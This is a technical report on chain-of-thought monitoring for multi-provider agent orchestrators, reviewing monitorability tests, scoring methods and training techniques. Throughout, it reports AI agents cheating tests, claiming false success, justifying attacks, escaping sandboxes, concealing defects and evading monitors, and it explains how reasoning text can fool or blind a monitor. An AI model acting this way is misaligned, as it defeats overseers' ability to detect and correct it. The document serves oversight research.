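A reader may misjudge written reasoning even if it reflects the computation. Li and colleagues, who distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, illustrate this with a case study in which DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. They found a direction in the model's internal activations associated with text that identifies a vulnerability, and held the activations along that direction at their average value while the model worked. This changed the verdict on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions.

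That is some evidence, though not strong, that the stated reasoning step reflects something that drives the answer. Only 36 of the 59 pairs of outputs could be compared, and the difference from the random directions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning and the final answer, plus a reference answer that no runtime monitor would have. Its accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Two people given the same material agreed moderately with each other, but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

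The jury unanimously accepted an analysis claiming that null characters inside a text string could make a C program write past the end of its reserved memory. The overflow can't happen this way, because a null marks the end of a string in C, and the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the first one. For example, if the text is "abc", a null and then "def", the measured length is 3. The program reserves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 bytes, which is exactly enough for two copies of "abc" and a final null.

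The test understates how well the jury would do in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a high share of cases that monitors get wrong. When the jury only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, its accuracy was 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, though this difference could be due to chance. A jury with models from three companies reached 0.71. The result is evidence that a plausible technical argument can fool a well-informed judge, but it does not show that judges are useless.

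### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In Li and colleagues' other case study, the hint is a claim in the prompt that a Stanford professor favours a wrong answer, and DeepSeek-14B often switches to it. The hint had changed the answer in half of the 22 test cases. GPT-5.4, given the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, classified all 22 correctly. This doesn't show that the reasoning helped, because a rule based only on the final answer also scored 22 out of 22. The changed answers all matched the hint, and the others were all correct.

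The researchers also looked for where in the model the hint takes effect. In seven tests, they copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it and measured how far the model moved back towards the correct answer. One search found promising places, but they failed when tested on other cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it. The monitor could therefore detect that an answer had changed, but the researchers could not explain how the hint had changed it.

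### From exam questions to an agent's actions

A runtime check that reads reasoning depends on three conditions: the text must reflect the model's computation, the action must depend on the text, and the judge must understand what it reads. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about such a check mark each condition as supported, unsupported or assumed. Passing VeriCoT's check does not establish any of the three.

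Developers can test for a suspected cause before they deploy an agent. They could run the purchasing agent many times with and without the approval rule in its prompt, stop each run before it places an order, and compare how often it splits the purchase. If splitting is much more common with the rule, the rule is influencing the agent, regardless of its written reasoning. As Bürger and colleagues point out about their own method, this kind of test can't establish the cause of any single answer. It also works only for causes that somebody thought to test. A model-agnostic orchestrator would need new tests for each model, because the models in Young's study differed widely.

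During a run, reasoning text is more useful for flagging an action than for approving it. If the laptop agent writes that separate orders will avoid the approval delay, the orchestrator has good reason to hold them for a manager. If the agent writes only that the supplier ships eight laptops at a time, the orchestrator should still add up the orders.

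## Reading the reasoning while the agent works: OpenAI's monitorability tests

A monitor has to detect something specific, such as an attack on an outside target, and an agent's written reasoning may reveal that even if it leaves out a lot. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, gives two reasons to expect this. First, some tasks require a written scratchpad, a point METR also makes. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it, though they might lose this habit or learn to override it. Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring as an extra layer of safety, but warn that innocent-looking text is weak evidence when a task needs no written reasoning. They also ask developers to measure monitorability and publish the results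 with each model.

In December 2025, OpenAI released *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which Guan, Wang and colleagues describe a large set of tests for this purpose. They stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't monitor an agent that reasons honestly in French. GPT-5 Thinking was the monitor in most of the tests.

### Three kinds of test

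To score a monitor, the researchers need to know the right verdict, and they can't simply look up whether a hint influenced a model. Guan and colleagues get around this in three ways:

- Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt, measure whether the agent's behaviour changes, and ask the monitor whether that thing influenced the agent. Some use the hints described in the previous section. Others are closer to ordinary use, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms, or storing the user's gender in the agent's memory before a request for financial advice.
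- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three routes, each based on particular results in relativity. If the agent gets the answer right, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can identify without the reasoning. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes the tests anyway, the agent must have cheated. The monitor has to predict this.

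In an intervention test, the monitor is always told that the prompt contained the change, even when it didn't. Otherwise, the monitor could guess the right verdict from its instructions.

The outcome-property tests support Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning a task requires and reasoning a model writes out of habit. In all but one group of tasks, the only missed violations that Guan and colleagues found seemed to come from wrong labels. In the remaining group, the agent's tools failed or essential information was missing, and the agent claimed success anyway. Such a false claim takes no planning, and some of the reasoning texts gave no sign of it.

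### A score that ignores how common violations are

Sensitivity is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes. Guan and colleagues multiply them:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags 90% of violations and passes 80% of harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it passes no harmless cases, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often the agent misbehaves, so researchers can use it to fairly compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

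Sensitivity is harder to calculate in an intervention test because some agents would have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model guesses among four options when it has no hint, so it picks the option in question 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, which brings the total to 85%. The researchers can observe only the 25% and the 85%. From these they calculate R, as in the thyroid study, to find the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused:

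R = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

The monitor's sensitivity is the share of hinted answers it flags divided by 0.71, capped at 1. If it flags 51 of 85 hinted answers, or 60%, its sensitivity is 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85.

There are also two kinds of harmless case: runs without the hint, and runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another option. The score uses the geometric mean of the two specificities so that a high specificity on one kind can't hide failures on the other. If the monitor passes all of the first kind and 81% of the second, the combined specificity is √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9, and the final score is 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77.

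The rule for sensitivity can overstate how well a monitor performs. In this example, the hint caused 80 of every 85 hinted answers. A monitor that flagged 60 of those 80 would get a perfect sensitivity score despite missing a quarter of them. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint. In process tests, the score is sensitivity alone, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the agent failed to use a valid route. An average over all the tests therefore mixes scores that measure slightly different things.

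*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code, and added a method for excluding questions on which a hint has little real effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the method uses one batch of answers to choose the questions and a second batch to score them, because using a single batch for both would favour questions on which the hint looked strong by chance. That report uses the tests to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that exposes its full reasoning, and finds the two equal on the process tasks.

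### Longer reasoning, smaller models and what the monitor sees

Longer reasoning generally made agents more monitorable. Monitors that saw only the reasoning, and none of the agent's actions, did much better than monitors that saw only tool calls, their results and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best.

Guan and colleagues also found that a developer can often replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one running at higher effort. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute in total. They call such overhead a "monitorability tax". An orchestrator can often set the reasoning effort in its request, so raising it may be the simplest way to make an agent easier to supervise.

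A weak monitor generally did better at monitoring a strong agent when the monitor reasoned for longer, and the gain was larger if it could read the agent's reasoning. In a preliminary experiment, asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies also helped in many of the tests.

All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models. That might partly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning scored lowest among the models tested, although its actions were relatively easy to monitor. Guan and colleagues left out the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3 models because they provided only summaries of their reasoning. A model-agnostic orchestrator may get only such summaries, and the tests didn't measure how much of the benefit of reading the full reasoning would remain.

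### When the full reasoning made the monitor worse

These results suggest that a monitor should see as much as possible, but in one AISI test, seeing the reasoning seems to have made the monitor miss more violations. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

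OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Exame reports that the card gives neither the number of records in this comparison nor the reason for the decline. The number matters because a gap of 32 percentage points could arise by chance with 15 records in each condition, but would be very unlikely to with 100.

One of several plausible explanations is that the reasoning contained excuses that the monitor accepted. In AISI's earlier tests, GPT-6 Astra justified attacks on outside targets by claiming that the attacks were harmless or that its surroundings weren't real. A monitor that sees only the agent's actions wouldn't see such justifications. In the laptop example, a monitor might flag three $8,000 orders to one supplier, then withdraw the flag after reading the agent's explanation that the supplier ships at most eight laptops at a time.

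A second possible explanation, which AISI raises, is that models from the same family may share blind spots. A third is that a long reasoning text distracts the monitor from a short but decisive action. Replacing the reasoning with harmless text of the same length would test the third explanation. Repeating the test with another company's monitor would help separate the second from the others, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

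The score also depends on false alarms. Exame reports no false-alarm rates, so suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 40% of harmless records when it saw only actions, and 5% when it also saw the reasoning. Its g-mean² would then be 0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49 without the reasoning and 0.49 × 0.95 = 0.47 with it, so the two set-ups would score about the same. Even so, someone guarding against serious harm would have reason to worry about a monitor that misses half of the violations.

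The AISI result comes from one simulation with one pair of models, so it doesn't overturn the finding that reasoning usually helps monitors, but it does show that reasoning doesn't always help. Guan and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem during OpenAI's training runs, where text in an agent's final response sometimes fooled their monitors. They suggest combining monitors that see different information. An orchestrator could run one monitor on the actions and another on everything, and hold an action if either monitor flags it. On AISI's records, such a pair would have missed at most 19%, but it would have raised more false alarms.

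### One violation in 10,000 actions

False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than in tests because violations are much rarer. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a violation. A monitor detects 81% of violations, like AISI's monitor with actions only, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions:

- 100 are violations, and the monitor flags 81 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.
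- The monitor therefore raises 10,080 alarms, of which 81 are right.

The monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is about 0.8%. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the review would take 840 hours and find 81 violations. The monitor still gets a respectable g-mean² of 0.80, because this score is designed not to depend on how common violations are. In a test where 29% of the records contained a violation, about 97% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

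For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one in 12,000 harmless actions. Having a second model check the alarms is more realistic. If that model confirms 90% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms, a person receives 173 cases, of which 73 are real. This assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they come from the same family.

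OpenAI monitors its models in several stages, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Programs first look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the whole transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. OpenAI replayed records from the Hugging Face incident through this system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

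This is better evidence than OpenAI's earlier claim that its production safeguards would have flagged the attack, but OpenAI built the system after the attack and knew what it had to catch. The system's performance in September is more convincing because the incident was new. A model in training got onto the live internet through a configuration fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. We can't tell from either case how many false alarms the system raises. Guan and colleagues say that false alarms from similar monitors had not been a major obstacle on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, but they give no figures.

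An orchestrator doesn't have to send every alarm to a person. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily make another attempt. Retrying works for a code draft, but if the monitor flags an action that the user needs, another attempt will probably produce the same action and the same alarm.

A monitor's detection rate in tests may also fail to carry over to real work because agents often recognise tests. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex. The figures cover only suspicions that the models wrote down. An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave or explain itself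 differently, in which case a monitor tuned on records of those tests would have learned from unrepresentative examples.

### Why monitorability may fall

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular cause for worry in the trends they measured. Nine months later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also shows that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Shorter reasoning therefore can't be the whole explanation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 Astra, where the company acknowledges that newer models can evade this kind of monitoring in some tests.

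Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could make its reasoning harder to monitor. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing in the training requires the reasoning to stay readable. Developers may also penalise long reasoning because it uses more computing time, and shorter reasoning is generally harder to monitor. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly warns that technical and commercial pressures could take away this way of observing a model's reasoning.

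The direct evidence is milder. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early on and then mostly held steady, with a considerable dip in the middle of the second run. Monitorability largely followed the length of the reasoning. This evidence covers only two runs, and both models are older than Astra.

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself could do more damage. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done this while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models.

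A different network design could also reduce how much a model has to write. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which the computation for each new word passes once through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text the model has written. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought at some point. Korbak and colleagues base their claim that hard tasks require written reasoning on this limit.

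A looped model weakens this constraint because it passes through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more computation in sequence without writing more. Its effective depth is the number of layers multiplied by the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model, has 48 layers and normally uses four loops, for an effective depth of 192. With eight loops, the depth is 384.

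Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested two Ouro models with four, six and eight loops. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt contained the right answer as a user's guess, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had relied on it. The other three tasks supplied a condition that the model was supposed to take into account. Extra loops lowered monitorability on three of the tasks in stress tests, where the prompt discouraged the model from revealing what it had used. The largest declines for the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, were:

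| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores changed little or followed no consistent pattern. The models solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four on most tasks, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the declines. In some of the deeper runs, the model seemed to work out the answer and use the user's guess only as a check, so a lower score may partly mean that the model relied less on the guess. With only four runs per question in each condition, it is hard to measure how much the guess influenced any one answer.

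Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Ouro experiment because the models also differed in their training data and methods. Together, the results suggest that extra unwritten computation can hide a cause on some tasks, but a looped design doesn't by itself make a model hard to monitor.

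Wang and colleagues mention two possible reasons for GPT-6 Astra's low monitorability. One is that Astra is a looped model, as outsiders have speculated. The other, simpler reason is that a more capable model makes fewer intermediate mistakes and needs less text to correct them. They cite a finding that Astra can solve complex reasoning problems without writing any reasoning. Whatever the cause, this ability leaves fewer tasks where a monitor can rely on the agent having to write down its plan.

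Someone who rents a model usually can't find out how much it computes between words. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies publish independently verified reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of steps a model can perform in sequence without writing anything readable. The reports would also cover prototypes that the companies use only internally. Outside evaluators could check the reports without seeing the models' designs by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

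OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of four layers of protection. OpenAI tests monitorability during training and before deployment, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. A sandbox restricts the agent whether or not its reasoning is readable, though the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped theirs.

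## Steering the reasoning text: instructions, inserted text and training

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but an orchestrator can also try to influence how the agent reasons. For example, it could require the purchasing agent to add up its spending with a supplier before each order, so that its reasoning takes into account that three $8,000 orders total $24,000. The orchestrator can put this instruction in the prompt, write part of the reasoning itself, or restrict which words the model can generate. The model's developer can also train it to reason differently.

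### Asking for a particular kind of reasoning

CoT-Control, a benchmark that researchers from three universities and OpenAI released in March 2026, measures chain-of-thought controllability, or how often a model obeys an instruction about its own reasoning text. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one such instruction. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, reason entirely in lowercase, or add a given word to every sentence of its reasoning.

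The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports how often models followed instructions about their reasoning text. This rate, called controllability, ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models scored below 10%. The same models followed instructions about their final answers 37.8–69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning and then used the word four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by at most four percentage points.

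OpenAI took these low scores as a good sign, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it either. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra obeyed the instruction in 60.9% of reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed in 16.1% of its texts and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. OpenAI compares texts of similar length because longer ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write less. (The 0.3% it reported for GPT-5.4 in March was for texts of 10,000 characters, so it isn't comparable.)

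Astra's controllability score rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't know why. In the March study, by contrast, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning text. As the score rose, Astra also got better at answering without writing any reasoning.

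In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. The text looks odd, but a monitor could still read the whole calculation. In another, Astra had to name a historical official while thinking about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. A monitor would learn nothing from that text about how Astra reached its answer. However, recalling a name needs no written steps. When a task does require written reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide it inside unrelated text.

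A more obedient model would help an orchestrator that relies on a running total in the reasoning. But if the agent writes "total so far $8,000, no approval needed" because the prompt asked for such a line, the line is weak evidence of why it is placing the order. A model that can leave out a word at a user's request may also be able to leave one out for reasons of its own, or because a prompt injection contained an instruction to do so. CoT-Control doesn't test this. Its designers call it a proxy, according to The Decoder, and a better test would use models that pursue unwanted goals on their own initiative.

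The orchestrator can avoid the conflict for the running total by making the total a required argument of the ordering tool. A program can then compare the agent's figure with the company's records, and the orchestrator doesn't have to tell the agent what to write in its reasoning.

### Writing guidance into the reasoning

A model generates each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so text inserted into its reasoning influences what comes next. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses this to guide a model without retraining it. If x is the prompt, r the reasoning so far and v a piece of guidance, the simplest version works as follows:

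- If r ends with a chosen trigger, the program adds v to r.
- Otherwise, the model adds its own next token, LM(x, r).

The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" that often comes before a change of direction. In one example, a user asks for an itinerary without commas. The program starts the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", and the model continues from there.

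The researchers tested four open models, three of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output). On IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with checkable instructions, the inserted sentence raised accuracy by 3 to 6.7 percentage points. On SEP, each item contains a main task and some data with an unrelated instruction buried in it, much like a prompt injection. The inserted sentence told the model to follow instructions in the task and none in the data. For comparison, the researchers also put a reminder in the prompt. The table gives the share of buried instructions that each model ignored:

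| Model | No guidance | Inserted sentence | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 31.4% | 36.2% | 43.4% |

According to the abstract, insertion significantly outperforms prompting, but here insertion did no better than a reminder on one model and worse on another. Using insertion and a reminder together always worked best and barely affected performance on the main task. Even in the best result, though, a third of the buried instructions still worked, which is far less protection than CaMeL gives.

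Insertion had a larger effect on harmful requests. On XSTest, the DeepSeek-based models originally refused fewer than 20% of them. Starting the reasoning with a sentence about being a helpful, respectful and honest assistant raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests, but the smallest refused more of them.

Guidance worked best at the start of the reasoning and less well in the middle or near the end. The researchers suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned in one direction for a while. This is a drawback for an orchestrator that intervenes only after a bad sign. If the laptop agent has already written that separate orders will avoid the approval delay, holding the order is safer than inserting a sentence about company policy. However, an agent often begins a new stretch of reasoning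 after a tool result, which would give the orchestrator many chances to insert guidance early. The tests didn't involve agents with tools, so it is unknown how well repeated insertions would work over a long task.

Inserted text also complicates monitoring. If the orchestrator inserts "I should add up today's orders first" and the record doesn't show who wrote it, a monitor may count the sentence as evidence that the agent is cautious. The orchestrator should therefore mark its additions in the record and judge the agent by what the agent writes and does afterwards.

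This method requires control over generation, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Most providers of closed models don't offer it, and the researchers warn that a public interface for it could help attackers get around safety training.

### Allowing only well-formed plans

Constrained decoding restricts the model's choice of tokens instead of adding any. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program that follows a grammar sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest:

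p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens), if t is allowed

p′(t) = 0, otherwise

Suppose the purchasing agent must write its plan in this small language, where each quoted word or number is one token:

```
plan   → step plan | "done"
step   → "compare" | "ask_manager" | "order" number
number → "8" | "16" | "24"
```

The first line defines a plan as either a step followed by another plan or the word "done". Only a number can follow "order". If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.3, "24" a probability of 0.1 and "enough" the remaining 0.6, the program rules out "enough" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

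Every finished plan now has the right form, but "order 8 order 8 order 8 done" is among them. A stricter grammar can prevent this particular plan:

```
plan → "compare" plan | "ask_manager" free | "order" "8" rest | "done"
rest → "compare" rest | "ask_manager" free | "done"
free → step free | "done"
```

The agent can now plan one order of eight laptops without approval, and it must include "ask_manager" before any further order. But the manager may refuse, and the grammar controls only the text of the plan, so something else has to check the manager's answer before the next order goes out. The grammar also doesn't contain the employee's request, so it would accept "ask_manager order 24 order 24 done" even if a prompt injection had persuaded the agent to buy 48 laptops instead of 24.

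A constrained plan can also hide what the model was about to write. Suppose that after the first order, the model gives "order" a probability of 0.9. The stricter grammar excludes it, so the model continues with "ask_manager", and a reviewer sees a plan that looks responsible. An orchestrator with access to the probabilities could record how much probability the grammar excluded at each step and treat a high figure as a warning.

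Constraining the whole chain of thought with a grammar would remove the doubts and explanations that make it worth reading. It makes more sense to constrain only the plan. The grammar should also let the model refuse or ask a question, because otherwise the model has to produce a plan for every request.

### Rewards that the reasoning doesn't mention

Training can change a model's reasoning in every later run. Penalising unwanted reasoning can remove it from the text without removing the behaviour. Yan and Hewitt (2026) show in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that reasoning can also become uninformative when training rewards only the output and the reward favours something other than what the prompt asks for.

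They trained each of three open models in two ways, with a reward that matched the task and with a faulty one. There were three tasks:

- Length. The prompt sets a word limit, and the faulty reward pays for exceeding it.
- Judging. The model compares a response by Gemini with one by Claude that people liked equally well. The faulty reward favours a 0.9 to 0.1 split for Gemini.
- Coding. The prompt asks for a correct program, and the faulty reward pays only if the program passes some of the ten tests but not all.

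Models trained on the faulty rewards produced the rewarded misbehaviour in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for the others. An LLM monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the violations. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times too much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the reasoning didn't contain the information it needed.

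Counting words would have caught every violation in the length task, and running all ten tests would have caught every violation in the coding task. An orchestrator therefore has reason to check outputs directly wherever a program can do so. The faulty rewards consistently favoured the wrong behaviour, while flaws in real training may reward it only occasionally.

Yan and Hewitt train the model to mention what its reward favours. An LLM compares high-reward and low-reward outputs from a first training run and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. Then they train the original model again, with this description in the prompt for half of the attempts. Each update treats the attempt as a response to the prompt without the description, so the model learns to mention what the reward favours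 even when the prompt doesn't describe it.

The monitor then flagged 85% of the violations. One coding model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still misbehaved in 79% of outputs, so the training mostly exposed the behaviour without correcting it. The training also caused some false alarms about models trained on the right reward, especially in the judging task. One of the descriptions explicitly identified the preference for Gemini. If the description is accurate, a developer may do better to repair the reward.

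### Training the reasoning to predict the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that helps to predict what the model does next. For each prompt x, the model produces n reasoning texts, each with an output. The reward for a reasoning text z with output o is

(1/|o|) · [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model gives the output and |o| is the output's length in tokens. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average across all the reasoning texts, the part in square brackets is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning is so generic that every text makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero. The training concentrates on the least informative texts. It uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

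A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as beginning its reasoning with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning.

They tried the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative:

- They had trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered an LLM judge's score for completeness and clarity from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on science questions. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.
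- They had trained a small Qwen model to pass the visible tests in coding tasks while evading a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6% of cases, and the monitor caught 37.4%.
- They had trained another GPT-OSS-120B model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Denials of real defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

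In the coding test, undetected cheats fell from about 85% to 17% of all outputs, mostly because the model cheated less, so the training changed its behaviour as well as its reasoning. Without the penalty, the model cheated even less, but it solved only 20.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 48.6% with the penalty. The monitor also falsely flagged 20.1% of honest outputs without the penalty, compared with 3.9% with it.

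The researchers created all three problems themselves, so the method may work less well on models that became hard to monitor in ordinary training. On the science questions, the method didn't noticeably increase controllability after they accounted for the length of the reasoning. If it had made the reasoning easier to manipulate as well as more informative, a monitor might have been no better off.

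Even reasoning that predicts an action perfectly may leave out the motive. The laptop agent would earn a high reward for writing "Order eight now, eight more in ten minutes and the last eight after that", even though this doesn't mention the approval limit. This reasoning would still help an orchestrator, which could add up the planned orders before the first one went out.

A model-agnostic orchestrator can't retrain the models it uses, so it depends on how each provider trained them. But it can run CoT-Control, which is open source, on every new model before relying on that model's reasoning. The jump in scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows that an old score may not hold for a new model, but measuring a new score requires access to the full reasoning text.

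## One orchestrator over several providers: what each model lets it see

Suppose the company in the laptop case wants to run its purchasing agent on whichever model suits the task, whether from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or an open-weight model on its own servers. The ordering tool, the approval rule and the company's records stay the same. But the orchestrator may receive the agent's full reasoning from one model and a short summary from another, and switching models may discard the reasoning altogether.

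### What comes back with each answer

Developers pay for the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models and can see how many there were, but can't read them. In a 2025 example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer asks o4-mini for a joke, and the model generates 148 tokens, of which 128 are reasoning. The orchestrator receives the joke, the token count and an empty list in place of a summary, because developers have to request summaries.

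The table compares OpenAI's interface in November 2026 with an open-weight model that the company runs itself.

| What the orchestrator can do | OpenAI's API | Open-weight model on own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw reasoning | No | Yes |
| Read a summary | On request, if the model supports it | Only if it has one written |
| Hold the reasoning as an encrypted block | Yes, if OpenAI doesn't store the response | Not needed |
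| Insert or edit reasoning | No | Yes |
| Carry reasoning over to the next call | Yes, within limits | Yes, by sending the text again |
| Carry reasoning over to another provider | No | Yes, as ordinary text |

Claude and Gemini are closer to OpenAI's column, since the versions that Guan and colleagues considered for their tests in 2025 supplied only summaries.

A shared data format can hide such differences. *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the specification for a "reasoning" item, which has separate fields for a summary, encrypted content and clear text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Many companies also reach models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to several providers. When a program asks GPT-6 Astra for its reasoning through Vercel's gateway, it gets a summary in the reasoning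 field. A monitor developed on an open-weight model's raw text would keep running after a switch to Astra, and no error message would warn the company that the monitor was now reading summaries. The orchestrator should therefore record which tier of reasoning each model supplied.

Raising the reasoning effort made agents easier to monitor in Guan and colleagues' tests, but the permitted settings vary from model to model, even within OpenAI's range. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, while some other models do. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface doesn't support tool calls with GPT-6 Astra, so an orchestrator built on that interface would need a separate connection to use Astra as an agent.

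### How an agent loses its reasoning between calls

OpenAI tells developers to send the reasoning items back with each tool result so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The API discards these items if the orchestrator does any of the following:

- It switches to another model family. GPT-5.6 Terra can use reasoning by GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.5 can't.
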